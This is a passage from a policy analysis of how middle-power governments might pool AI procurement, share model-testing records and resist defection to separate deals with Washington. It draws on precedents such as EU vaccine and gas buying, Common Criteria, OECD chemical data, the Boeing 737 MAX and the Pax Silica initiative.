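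These cases cannot show how likely joint programmes are to succeed, because they are famous, mostly European and heavily weighted towards aircraft. Advocates choose Airbus because it worked, but sceptics can just as easily choose Concorde or Gaia-X. A fair test would need a list of every joint programme that governments seriously considered, including the many that ended before they had a name.

Airbus was also lucky in its competitors. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas both built three-engined wide-bodies and competed for the same customers. Boeing did not have a twin-engined wide-body in service until 1982, eight years after the A300. In AI, American and Chinese developers already compete in almost every kind of general-purpose model. If there is a comparable opening, it is more likely in industrial AI.

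The greatest difference between these programmes and AI development is speed. Airbus built versions of the A300 for more than 30 years, so it could recover from slow early sales and repay loans gradually. A better model may replace a leading AI model within months. Cooperation delayed British defence programmes by an average of 11 months. At the growth rate Abecassis and colleagues estimate, the cost of a leading training run would more than double in that time.

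The comparison with earlier programmes works better for assets that go out of date more slowly than AI models. A power connection, a data-centre building or a team of experienced testers will still be useful after several generations of models, so a partnership that starts a year late loses much less.

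## What earlier joint buying and shared certification achieved

The EU has twice pooled its members' purchases in an emergency, for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 and for natural gas after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Regulators of computer security, chemicals and aircraft have accepted one another's tests for decades, though they have sometimes regretted it. These cases are more useful precedents than joint aircraft programmes, which offer little guidance on buying or testing together.

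### COVID-19 vaccines

In June 2020 the 27 EU member states authorised the European Commission to buy vaccines on their behalf. According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022), a steering board with one representative per country approved each contract. Commission officials and negotiators from seven member states bargained with the manufacturers. They settled the price, volume and liability with a company before formally inviting it to tender, so the tenders had little effect on the terms.

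By November 2021 the European Commission had signed 11 contracts with eight Covid-19 vaccine manufacturers, worth about €71 billion. They covered up to 4.6 billion doses, about half of them optional. Most were advance purchase contracts, in which the EU paid some of a manufacturer's costs up front in return for the right to buy a set number of doses if regulators approved the vaccine. These upfront payments totalled more than €2.55 billion by the end of 2021.

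| | EU | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of organised buying | 18 June 2020 | 17 April 2020 | 15 May 2020 |
| Doses secured | Up to 4.6 billion | 417 million | 1.7 billion |
| Average price per dose | About €15 | About £10 | About $17 |
| Priority in a shortage | In none of the eight advance contracts | In four of the first five contracts | Through the Defense Production Act |

The EU does not seem to have obtained a lower price by buying more, although the three buyers chose different mixtures of vaccines. It also started two months after Britain. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands had moved faster as a group and announced a deal with AstraZeneca on 13 June. The Commission then took over that deal for all member states.

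Pooling spread the risk across the eight manufacturers, which used four different technologies and offered more candidates than most small countries could have backed alone. When AstraZeneca and Janssen each delivered only a third of the doses due by mid-2021, extra deliveries from Pfizer and BioNTech covered the gap. By the end of that year, members had received almost 952 million doses and fully vaccinated 80% of adults.

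The worst dispute was with AstraZeneca, which delivered 30 million doses in the first quarter of 2021 instead of 120 million. Its contract gave the Commission no specific remedy, so the Commission sued. In June a Brussels court found that the company had intentionally breached the contract by giving the UK priority and not supplying the EU from two factories, one Dutch and one British. The court ordered it to deliver 50 million doses by 27 September or pay €10 for each missing dose, up to €500 million. The two sides settled on 3 September, nine months after AstraZeneca first warned of a shortfall.

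Britain had about a seventh of the EU's population but better protection in a shortage, because its negotiators had asked for priority. The US government had even stronger powers, since it could legally require companies to fill its orders first and stop them from exporting. The Commission negotiated penalties and discounts for late delivery in some later contracts, but the auditors concluded it had limited leverage when supplies ran short.

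The auditors also criticised how the largest deal came about. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen conducted the preliminary talks with Pfizer and BioNTech on a contract for 900 million doses, without the joint negotiating team. When the auditors asked for records of those talks, the Commission provided none. Demand then fell, and in 2023 the Commission renegotiated the contract so that members could take fewer doses over a longer period. A coalition buying AI would face a similar risk if it signed a multi-year contract for a model that might be out of date within months.

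### Natural gas

The EU's gas scheme, AggregateEU, required much less of its members. The European Commission's *Joint gas purchasing* (2023) explains that companies submitted the amounts they wanted, and the platform added them up, invited bids from suppliers outside Russia and matched buyers with sellers. Nobody had to buy, and any contract was a private matter between the companies. Governments did, however, have to make sure that companies submitted a minimum amount of demand, linked to what the country needed to fill its gas stores, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Joint Gas Purchase Platform Kicks Off*.

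In April 2023, 25 suppliers offered the platform's buyers more than 13.4 billion cubic metres of gas, against demand of 11.6 billion, according to *For AggregateEU Participants*, a page by PRISMA, the company that ran the matching. Supplier interest had cooled by the fourth round that winter, when 13 suppliers offered slightly less than buyers wanted (Eunews, 2023). Over five short-term rounds, buyers requested more than 55 billion cubic metres, and the platform matched more than 43 billion with offers. The European Commission's *AggregateEU* page calls these results excellent.

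However, a match only introduces a buyer to a seller. *EU Joint Purchasing of Gas* (2023), an analysis from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, proposed a better test: whether companies signed contracts at lower prices than they could have found in the existing market. It found little information on contracts or prices. Serbia Energy, a regional news site, reports that about 1 billion cubic metres of gas was under contract at the platform's peak, or 2% of potential demand. This source is weak, and the true amount could be much higher.

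In 2024 the EU's auditors reported that they could not determine what the joint gas-buying platform added to existing gas exchanges and had found no market failure for it to correct, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *EU joint gas-buying effort fails to ignite market*. The platform did appear to help small companies that otherwise struggled to reach international suppliers. Small AI buyers, such as a Baltic ministry or a regional hospital, might benefit in the same way even if the coalition never changed the terms that large buyers get.

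### When pooling helps, and whether AI qualifies

Joint buying should work best when the product is standard, several sellers compete for the order and members do not buy outside the pool. Gas met the first two conditions about as well as any product can. But large energy companies already had suppliers and a working market, so they had little reason to buy through the platform.

The vaccines differed, but governments would accept any that worked. Members had also promised not to negotiate separately with the same manufacturers. This did not prevent every separate deal. Hungary bought Russian and Chinese vaccines, which the joint contracts did not cover, and Germany reportedly arranged extra doses from BioNTech. Members still stayed in the pool, probably because it gave each of them a share in several vaccines when nobody knew which would succeed.

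The contrast suggests that a commitment to buy matters more than a standard product. If a pool announces demand for 100,000 AI licences but its members have promised to buy only 20,000, a sensible supplier will offer the discount for 20,000.

Frontier AI is standardised enough to buy jointly for some purposes. Several models can translate a letter or summarise a report, so a pool could order a service that passes a set test without naming the model. It could also commit to a level of spending and keep the right to switch to newer models, which would avoid the problem with the Pfizer contract. Cyber defence is harder to pool because the second-best model may be a poor substitute. Computing time is easier to pool because an hour on a given Nvidia processor is worth much the same in Finland as in France.

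Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete on price and quality, which helps a pool that wants a discount. But all three are subject to US jurisdiction, so their competition does less for buyers who fear US government control over their suppliers. The vaccine buyers spread their risk across European and American manufacturers. An AI pool would similarly need at least one supplier outside US jurisdiction, or an open-weight model that it already had running.

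Side purchases would be harder to notice in AI than in vaccines. A ministry may already get an AI assistant as part of its Microsoft licence and renew the licence without a separate tender for the assistant. The members of a pool would have to agree on whether such renewals count as side purchases. Otherwise, the supplier could undercut the joint contract by offering each ministry a cheaper bundle.

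The pool should also ask for priority during shortages when it negotiates its first contract. A developer without enough computing power to serve everyone has to decide which customers wait. The EU's early vaccine contracts show that a large order does little to help a buyer that has not agreed on its priority in advance. American law might still override such a clause.

### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for checking the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory examines the product, and a certification body, usually a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under an arrangement dating from 2000, the other members accept that certificate. Some members both issue and accept certificates, while others only accept them. Cyprus joined the second group in August 2025, according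 to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025).

The Common Criteria standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means the laboratory examined the product more deeply, which does not necessarily make the product more secure. Member countries used to recognise one another's certificates up to EAL4. Since 2014 they have recognised them only up to EAL2, unless the laboratory followed a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements that members write together for one type of product. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page by Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, lists the current limits.

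The members chose the lower limit because they wanted evaluations that different laboratories could repeat and compare. According to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), two nations objected. *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), a blog post by atsec, which tests products under the standard, gave a blunter explanation, that some nations had apparently decided they could not trust other nations' certificates at the levels they had previously accepted. Atsec had an interest in defending deeper evaluations, but its explanation is plausible. A deep evaluation depends on the examiner's skill, so two competent laboratories may reach different conclusions. A simple checklist gives consistent results but misses more.

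In atsec's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013), Helmut Kurth recalled helping to write common requirements for operating systems. The participants agreed fairly easily on what a system should do, but found it "hard to impossible" to agree on how to examine it. One national body at first objected to letting evaluators read an open-source product's source code, because that would make evaluations harder to compare. The AI institutes had the same problem when their British and American teams prompted the same model differently.

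Members of a smaller European group, SOG-IS, accept one another's certificates at higher levels, up to EAL4 for most products and up to EAL7 for smart cards and some secure hardware, according to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Countries seem more willing to trust one another's most demanding tests when the group is small and the range of products is narrow.

Since June 2019 both groups have limited how long certificates remain valid because, as SOG-IS explains, threats change after the test. *Common Criteria Evaluation*, a technical guide, also mentions the complaint that a software version may already be outdated by the time it is certified.

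### Chemical safety data

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the most successful of these systems. Since 1981 its members have had to accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the work followed OECD test methods and rules of good laboratory practice. The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* lists seven non-member countries that have joined the system, including Brazil, India and Singapore.

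Members must accept each other's test data, but each still decides for itself whether a chemical is safe enough. A Japanese regulator cannot demand that a company repeat a valid toxicity test from Germany, though it can still judge the chemical too dangerous for Japan. This makes the obligation tolerable for countries that disagree about risk.

National inspectors check the laboratories, and a team of foreign inspectors reviews each national programme every ten years. A member with good reason to doubt a laboratory can ask the responsible country for information about it. Companies can tell the OECD if a country rejects a study that it should have accepted. This system took time to build, as the OECD began working on chemicals in 1971, ten years before the binding decision.

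The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that its wider chemical safety programme saves more than €309 million a year after costs, mostly by avoiding repeat tests. Testing one new pesticide ingredient costs a company about €21.5 million. The OECD assumed, based on industry surveys, that without the programme a second country would reject 35% of the data on new pesticides and 30% of the data on industrial chemicals.

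Those percentages are guesses about what would happen without the programme, and the OECD was assessing its own work. The €8.4 million in costs covers meetings and central staff but apparently not the national inspectors. Still, if the programme prevented only half as many repeat tests as the OECD assumed, it would save about €150 million a year, so the case for sharing test data holds even if the estimate is far too generous.

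Savings in AI would be much smaller at first, because evaluating a model usually costs far less than testing a pesticide. The larger benefit would be sharing scarce reviewers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can go wrong when countries accept a supplier state's tests of its own companies. In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX. European regulators had come to rely largely on the FAA for American aircraft and were reducing their own involvement, according to The National's *Europe pledges closer scrutiny of future US jets*. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had pushed the nose down.

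The FAA invited experts from nine foreign authorities to join a review of how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, some of whom reportedly faced undue pressure. It also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Foreign regulators who accepted the American certificate were therefore relying partly on Boeing's assessment of its own aircraft.

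MCAS had also changed during certification, from a fairly mild function into a much more aggressive one, but Boeing did not update all of the safety documents. Boeing had derived the MAX from a design first certified in 1967, so the rules for modified aircraft applied. Those rules made the change to MCAS easier to miss because they required a fresh assessment only of the changed parts and the areas they affected, not of every interaction across the aircraft.

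After the second crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) banned the MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA grounded it. EASA then insisted on certifying Boeing's design changes without delegating any of the work to the FAA, according to AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019). EASA cleared the aircraft in January 2021, after regulators in the United States, Brazil and Canada had done so, according to Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX to return* (2021). The FAA had lifted its ban ten weeks before EASA did.

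EASA could do this because it had about 800 staff and long experience of certifying Airbus aircraft. Even so, its director, Patrick Ky, told AIN that checking every software analysis by a manufacturer was "simply impossible", so EASA concentrated on whatever was critical to safety. A country with no expert testers could have grounded the aircraft, but would have had to rely on others to judge when it could fly again.

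The case does not show that countries should stop relying on one another. Commercial flying remained very safe under this system, with about one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights in the five years before the review. Repeating every test in every country would also take up the time of the few experts available. But a country that accepts foreign tests needs to know who actually performed them and have enough expertise to investigate the most dangerous functions itself.

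Random retesting would probably catch a careless foreign tester but miss a single fault like MCAS. Suppose a coalition retests one AI system in ten at random, and every retest is accurate. If the foreign tester has passed 20 systems that should have failed, the coalition has an 88% chance of catching at least one of them. If only one system has a hidden fault, the chance is 10%. The coalition should therefore also choose some retests by how much harm a failure could do.

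American testing of AI has a similar weakness, because the government that tests the models also wants to export them. Its testers may be excellent, but other governments should ask for the full test records and the right to rerun the tests. During the 17 days in autumn 2026 when Washington wanted Britain's institute to wait, any foreign government that needed early evidence about a new American model would have had to rely on the American testers or the developer.

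### What an accepted AI certificate would need

A ministry could rely on a foreign AI certificate if the test were stable, the certificate named a specific version of the product and someone inspected the testers, but AI certification currently does not fully meet any of these conditions.

| Requirement | Chemicals | Security products | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable test | OECD test guidelines | Common requirements for some product types | Tests that leading models quickly outgrow |
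| Defined version | A substance that stays the same | A named version with a time-limited certificate | A hosted system that the developer can change overnight |
| Inspection of testers | National inspectors, with foreign reviews every ten years | Licensing and periodic reviews by other members | No shared system |

Rapid change undermines the second requirement most. Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026 with a new filter, which would have made a certificate from June out of date. And if testing and review take four months and the developer replaces the product after six, agencies can use the certificate for only two months.

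Buyers could solve part of this problem through their contracts. These would require the supplier to put a permanent label on each version of the whole system, including its filters and connected tools, keep that version available for an agreed period and announce every change. A tester would run a short automated test on the whole system after each change and repeat the full test after a major one. If a filter changed, testing only the new filter would repeat the mistake in the rules for modified aircraft. Open-weight models are easier to certify because a buyer can check that the file it downloaded is identical to the one the institute tested, though the software around the model may differ.

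A stable test is harder to provide. Public questions end up in training data, and better models soon answer nearly all of them. Institutes could keep the method constant while replacing the questions and keeping some unpublished. To check that a new set is about as hard as the old one, they could run the same older open-weight model on both. If it scores 60% on one and 85% on the other, the sets are not comparable. This works for tests with clear answers, but less well for judging whether an agent behaved sensibly over a long task.

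The lack of inspections for testers is the easiest gap to close, because inspections cover people and procedures that do not change with every model. Under a new EU scheme, private companies have taken over issuing Common Criteria certificates from national agencies, but the wider international arrangement requires government supervision. Sweden's certification agency, CSEC, will license these companies and review each certificate that is to carry the international mark, according to its *CCRA-certificate approval* (2025). Reviewers from other member countries may also examine sample certificates, interview staff and visit the companies. AI institutes could visit one another in the same way and rescore a sample of old test records. They already know from the Network's joint exercises which mistakes to look for.

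Separating data from decisions, as the OECD does, would suit AI too. Canada could accept Singapore's records of how an agent handled private data in French and still decide that the agent was not safe enough for a Quebec hospital. The institutes would not first have to agree on a pass mark, something the Network has so far avoided doing. Many countries could start by accepting one another's routine tests of this kind, while only the few institutes able to check one another's work would do the same for deeper tests, such as those for hacking ability.

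## Why members might defect, and what could hold them together

The American offer of an "Atlantic Airbus" in 1966 came to nothing, but it made Britain doubt its partners. Members of an AI coalition could receive similar offers. Every member gains if the group is strong but may gain more from a separate deal with Washington, which economists call a collective action problem. Defection means leaving the group, or breaking its terms, for a better offer elsewhere.

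### Five members and a side offer

In this hypothetical example, five governments plan a shared reserve of computing power and downloadable models. It costs €40 billion, split equally among those who take part, and needs at least four members to succeed. If it succeeds, it is worth €15 billion to each of them. If all five take part, each pays €8 billion and gains €7 billion overall.

The supplier state then offers a €6 billion package of model access and chip licences to any member that leaves. That member can also keep using some of what the others build, such as a published model, and this is worth another €3 billion as long as the project survives.

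| Members still in | Gain from staying, if the others stay | Gain from leaving, no safeguards | Gain from leaving, members-only access | Gain from leaving, €3 billion deposit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | €7 billion | €9 billion | €6 billion | €6 billion |
| Four | €5 billion | €6 billion | €6 billion | €3 billion |

Without safeguards, the first member leaves because it would gain €9 billion by leaving and only €7 billion by staying. The other four now pay €10 billion each and gain only €5 billion, so a second member leaves and accepts the supplier state's €6 billion offer. With three members left, the project fails. The supplier state no longer needs to offer anyone anything, and the last three also leave, having lost whatever they had spent. Even the first member to leave ends up with €6 billion, less than the €7 billion it would have gained if everyone had stayed, because there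 is no longer a project to use for free.

A government that foresaw this would stay, provided it trusted the other four to stay too. If it expected one of them to leave, it would do better to leave as well, so a rumour of a side deal could do as much damage as a real one.

Restricting the results to members removes the free €3 billion, so nobody wants to leave first. But if one member leaves anyway, perhaps after an election, the remaining four are as tempted to leave as before. A €3 billion deposit that leavers forfeit holds the group together whether or not one member has already left. The supplier state could still persuade a first member to leave, but it would have to offer more than €7 billion, compared with more than €4 billion without the deposit.

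Members-only access also conflicts with one of the better ideas for joint investment, which is to build open models like Switzerland's Apertus. Because anyone can download these models, they are the hardest assets for Washington to switch off, but they also give members the least reason to stay. A coalition can deny a member that leaves time on its computers, but it can't deny it an open model.

### What each member stands to lose

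Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for security as well as technology. The United States has treaties to defend Japan and South Korea and keeps troops in both. It has no such treaty with Taiwan, which relies on American weapons and on Beijing's uncertainty about what the United States would do in a war. To get these governments to defect, an American negotiator would only have to hint that this protection might weaken. No deposit that a finance ministry would accept could outweigh that threat.

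Brookings thinks Washington might use security ties in this way, along with licence conditions on advanced processors, stricter terms in cloud contracts, and trade measures on semiconductors. The three East Asian governments can probably join technical work on testing or contract wording without much risk, but they are much less likely to join anything that American officials see as a rival to American companies.

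Britain has close intelligence ties with the United States, and its AI Security Institute depends on American developers for early access to models. Leicht considers Britain the ally most likely to receive a special offer, such as large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and doubts that it would refuse. Britain's record supports that doubt, since it dealt with Washington on its own in both of the 2026 disputes over access.

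Canada has more reason to look for other partners because its relations with Washington have worsened quickly. But it is also heavily exposed to American trade pressure, as its retreat over the digital tax showed.

Inside the EU, the temptation to defect comes mainly from rivalry between members. Brookings describes governments competing over where computing power will go, whose company will lead, who will pay and who will get the jobs. The gigafactory tender could sharpen this rivalry because it allows at most seven sites. Unless consortia spread a site across borders, at least 11 of the 18 member states that signed the joint purchasing agreement will help pay for computing time without hosting a centre. France also has Mistral to promote, while Germany has a stake in the success of Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha.

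Japan and South Korea have their own reasons to distrust each other. Japan imposed export restrictions in 2019, after South Korean court rulings on forced labour under Japanese colonial rule. Tokyo denied a connection, and the restrictions lasted until 2023. A plan that needs both Japanese materials and Korean memory chips would be vulnerable to another such dispute. The two countries already work together in larger groups, including the Network of evaluation institutes, so a coalition should avoid arrangements that depend on a direct bargain between them.

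### How Taiwan could take part

Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China opposes its membership of intergovernmental bodies. Taiwan still belongs to the WTO procurement agreement as a separate customs territory, and to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) as an economy. At APEC's November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, the founder of the computer company Acer represented Taiwan's president, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026).

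A friendly host can also help. Palau enabled Taiwan's foreign minister to appear at a gathering of Pacific nations to which Taiwan does not belong, according to Focus Taiwan's *Foreign minister thanks Palau for PIF summit arrangements* (2026). In September, Taiwan also launched its own intergovernmental organisation for disaster management. Huljak's *A table, not a seat* (2026) reports that President Lai called it the first that Taiwan had led and established in 55 years.

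An AI coalition could open membership to "economies" or let public agencies sign instead of governments. Taiwan's testers could then exchange records with Canada's under an agreement between two institutes. These arrangements work less well for bargaining over chips. TSMC's factories are among the six economies' strongest assets, but Taiwan would be foolish to risk American goodwill for a group in which it was only a guest.

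### Pax Silica

The United States has built a coalition, Pax Silica, while middle powers have debated forming their own. The American-led initiative aims to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) lists the seven countries that signed the initiative's non-binding founding declaration on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

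Qatar joined Pax Silica on 12 January 2026, according to MeriTalk, and the United Arab Emirates and Greece soon followed. Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica* reports that India signed in February and the Philippines in April. Sweden and Finland had also joined by the time Norway did on 6 May. The State Department announced nine more parties on 25 June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The EU signed that day, and Kazakhstan also joined in June. Counts differ slightly, but ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists 25 signatories by August.

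Taiwan endorsed the declaration's principles in a joint statement with Washington in January, but the statement did not mention whether Taiwan could sign, according to Focus Taiwan. TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026) reported that Taiwan attended the June summit as a non-signatory.

The EU took three months to agree. On 27 March its members failed to authorise the European Commission to negotiate entry to Pax Silica. France feared that the initiative would mainly serve American economic interests and objected to its US-centred governance, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. France said seven other countries had taken the same line, according to Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026). Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026) reports that France described the initiative as little short of an attempt to colonise Europe.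 Several governments also wanted to know whether it would limit the EU's freedom to set rules on export controls and foreign investment.

Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were in favour, and the Commission offered assurances that the declaration was not legally binding. But the debate seems to have shifted because Greece, Finland and Sweden had already joined by themselves. As in the five-member example, each country that left the common position made waiting less attractive for the others. Ambassadors approved EU membership on 3 June, the day the Commission proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act.

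When the EU signed the declaration, the order against Fable 5 was 13 days old and the model was still unavailable. The June order made no exception for earlier members, even though the declaration commits members to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology.

The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* sets out the case for joining, which is that Europe cannot make enough advanced chips alone and would do better to shape the rules from inside. Critics reply that Europe has joined a group that Washington created and leads. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objects that the European Parliament held no debate before the EU joined and that nobody published an impact assessment. The non-binding text gives Europe little influence, but it is also easy to leave. The greater risk is that members will get used to negotiating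 with Washington instead of with one another.

Ten governments, including Japan, South Korea and the UK, went further on 15 November by signing the San Francisco Declaration. It adds plans for five working groups and a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The EU was not among the ten, but Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign individually within days. If they did, EU members stayed united for less than five months.

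More than 70 organisations in the Philippines oppose an industrial hub planned there under Pax Silica, partly because it could strain water and electricity supplies. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a fund for the initiative, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this the department had spent.

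### The draft letter on "duplicative initiatives"

In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about countries that join more than one AI grouping (AsiaOne, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026). In the letter, addressed to the 35 governments that had signed a separate American statement on AI in June, the department called membership of Pax Silica a commitment that a country could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not find out when the department would send the letter or whether it might change the text first.

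Washington's immediate concern was Kazakhstan, which had also joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. China has used its hold over critical minerals against the United States in their tariff war, so American officials want dependable suppliers of their own. One official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining an initiative that China had designed to advance another. That position is reasonable, because a group that shares plans for protecting sensitive technology has to consider what else its members have signed.

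Brookings points out, however, that the draft never names China. Its wording could cover a European-Japanese computing project as easily as a Chinese organisation. If it did, middle powers would have to ask whether they could stay in Pax Silica and still build anything independent together.

China was probably the target, given the reasons officials gave. But a later official who disliked a middle-power project could still use such a broad rule against it. The draft's two conditions offer some protection, since an initiative must be duplicative and also have conflicting expectations. Joint testing would be hard to describe that way, because the United States belongs to the Network. A jointly owned competitor to OpenAI would be easier to attack, as would a purchasing rule that favoured members' companies over American ones.

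Expulsion would be a weak punishment in itself. Even if Washington divided the whole $250 million fund equally among the other 24 signatories, each would receive about $10 million. Members would worry more about what might follow, such as slower chip licences. In response, a coalition could cite the Pax Silica Declaration's call for "reducing excessive dependencies" and ask Washington, ideally before spending much money, to confirm in writing that joint work among allies is compatible with membership.

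### Deposits, votes and exits

Leicht wants members of a frontier project to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a form they could not take back if they defected. Each would own shares in the resulting company but lose its initial investment if it pulled out too early. This is a larger version of the deposit in the example. It would work better for cash than for buildings, because a country that hosts a data centre controls the site regardless of the contract. An independent trustee could hold the cash, and members could avoid putting too much of the hardware in one country.

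A commitment that is too strong can keep a bad project going, as Concorde's treaty did because it had no exit clause. A member should therefore lose its deposit if it leaves for a better offer, but not if it leaves because the project has failed. Members could agree on tests in advance, such as a working service by a certain date at no more than 150% of the planned cost. If the project failed them, any member could leave and recover its share of the unspent money.

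Linking access to contributions gives members another reason to stay. Leicht would also let outside countries buy guaranteed access, in a tier below full membership and without full voting rights. This might appeal to Japan or Britain, because they could secure access without joining a bloc that Washington opposed. But if the terms were too generous, full members would have less reason to take the political risk of belonging. Outsiders should therefore pay more for the same service or come later in the queue when capacity is short.

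Voting rules affect how easily an outsider can block the group. If five members must agree unanimously, a supplier state has to win over only one of them to stop a decision. If four votes are enough, it has to win over two. But under a supermajority rule, an outvoted government may have to pay for something it opposed. Members could require unanimity for new financial obligations and a supermajority for everything else, such as which models to host.

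Weighting votes by economic size would not suit this group, because the EU accounts for roughly 60% of the six economies' combined output and could block any proposal that needed more than 40% of the votes. Other members would have to wait for the EU's 27 governments to agree among themselves. One vote per member would be fairer to Canada or Taiwan, but the EU would be unlikely to accept it for a project it mostly paid for. A plausible compromise is a double majority, which would require support from most members and from members who provide most of the funding.

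Starting small makes agreement easier, and Pax Silica shows how fast a group can grow when joining requires little of new members. But a small group can be more fragile if it needs every member. The safest projects can continue after a member leaves. If one of five governments stops using a common contract clause, the other four can keep it, and test records remain useful after the institute that produced them has left. A frontier model that depends on one member's money and another's chips could not continue if either left.

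### The EU's anti-coercion law

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, is meant to deter other countries from using or threatening trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The Commission investigates suspected coercion, normally for up to four months. The Council then normally has eight weeks to decide whether coercion has occurred. If talks fail, the EU can respond with measures including tariffs, limits on services and exclusion from public contracts.

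The Council can make a finding with a qualified majority, 55% of member states with 65% of the population, so Washington could not block one by winning over a single government. The possible responses also suit a dispute over AI, because American companies earn a great deal from selling digital services in Europe.

The law would cover a threat to withhold chips unless the EU abandoned a joint project. It is poorly suited to the order against Fable 5, which demanded nothing of Europe, and the 18-day suspension ended long before an investigation would have. The law also doesn't cover inducements. Washington could promise Poland or Italy priority access to new models, which would coerce no one but might have the same effect on the coalition.

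The law guarantees nothing to countries outside the EU, though it lets the Commission coordinate with others facing similar pressure. A wider coalition could promise that all members would respond if Washington punished one for taking part, but that promise would be hard to believe. German ministers would have to risk tariffs on German cars to defend a Canadian computing centre, and American officials would know how reluctant they were.

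### Britain and Canada try to lead

In April 2026, Britain approached France, Germany and Canada about working together on AI. A group of four would be easier to run than a large alliance, but only the EU could give British or Canadian companies a general right to bid for French and German public contracts. The group would be better suited to testing and research, where national governments have more freedom.

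Britain's newer plan, which has a different purpose, is to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use among the compact's subjects. Disclosure of incidents would help foreign buyers of American models. But the G20 includes the United States and China and works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text. The G20 also excludes Taiwan. The compact might make AI safer, but it would not give middle powers an alternative supplier.

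The alliance that Canada and the EU launched in October is less ambitious in its membership but more concrete, since Canada already takes part in both EuroHPC and SAFE. Of the three efforts, it is the most likely to produce something a third country would want to join.

Britain could join too, but it has been keeping its options open. It signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration two weeks before its prime minister announced the plan for the Manchester Compact. That is sensible for a country with close ties to both sides, but it gives potential partners little reason to think Britain would turn down a better offer from Washington.

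### The case for separate deals

If defection is so tempting, governments might do better to negotiate individually with the United States from the start. Leicht calls a strategy of access deals, effective adoption and closer ties with American companies "our best shot". This strategy costs far less than building a frontier model and does not require several governments to trust one another. A country that hosts American data centres and supplies American developers also gives those companies a reason to argue for it in Washington. Britain regained early access for its testers in October, which suggests that patient lobbying can work.

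This strategy's weakness is that it depends on the government that caused the problem. Leicht concedes that economic incentives do not truly bind the current administration and that access deals will not work in every scenario. An official who can withdraw a model in an evening can also override a promise to an ally, unless Congress or a court prevents it. An access deal therefore needs a fallback, which costs each country less if several share it.

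Separate deals also make allies compete with one another. Priority access to a new model is valuable when capacity is scarce, but only if others lack it. If Britain, Japan and Canada each made concessions to get priority, none would gain an advantage over the others. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* makes a similar point about chips, arguing that a fragmented Europe bargains badly and is easier for Washington to manage.

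Governments could combine the two approaches by negotiating separately but showing one another the terms, so that an offer to one became the starting point for the rest. A side offer worth €6 billion to one member would then cost Washington €30 billion if all five demanded the same. They could also promise one another to reject any clause that barred them from buying, testing or investing together. They would give up nothing by promising this unless Washington insisted on such a clause, and any government that broke the promise would at least have to do so openly.
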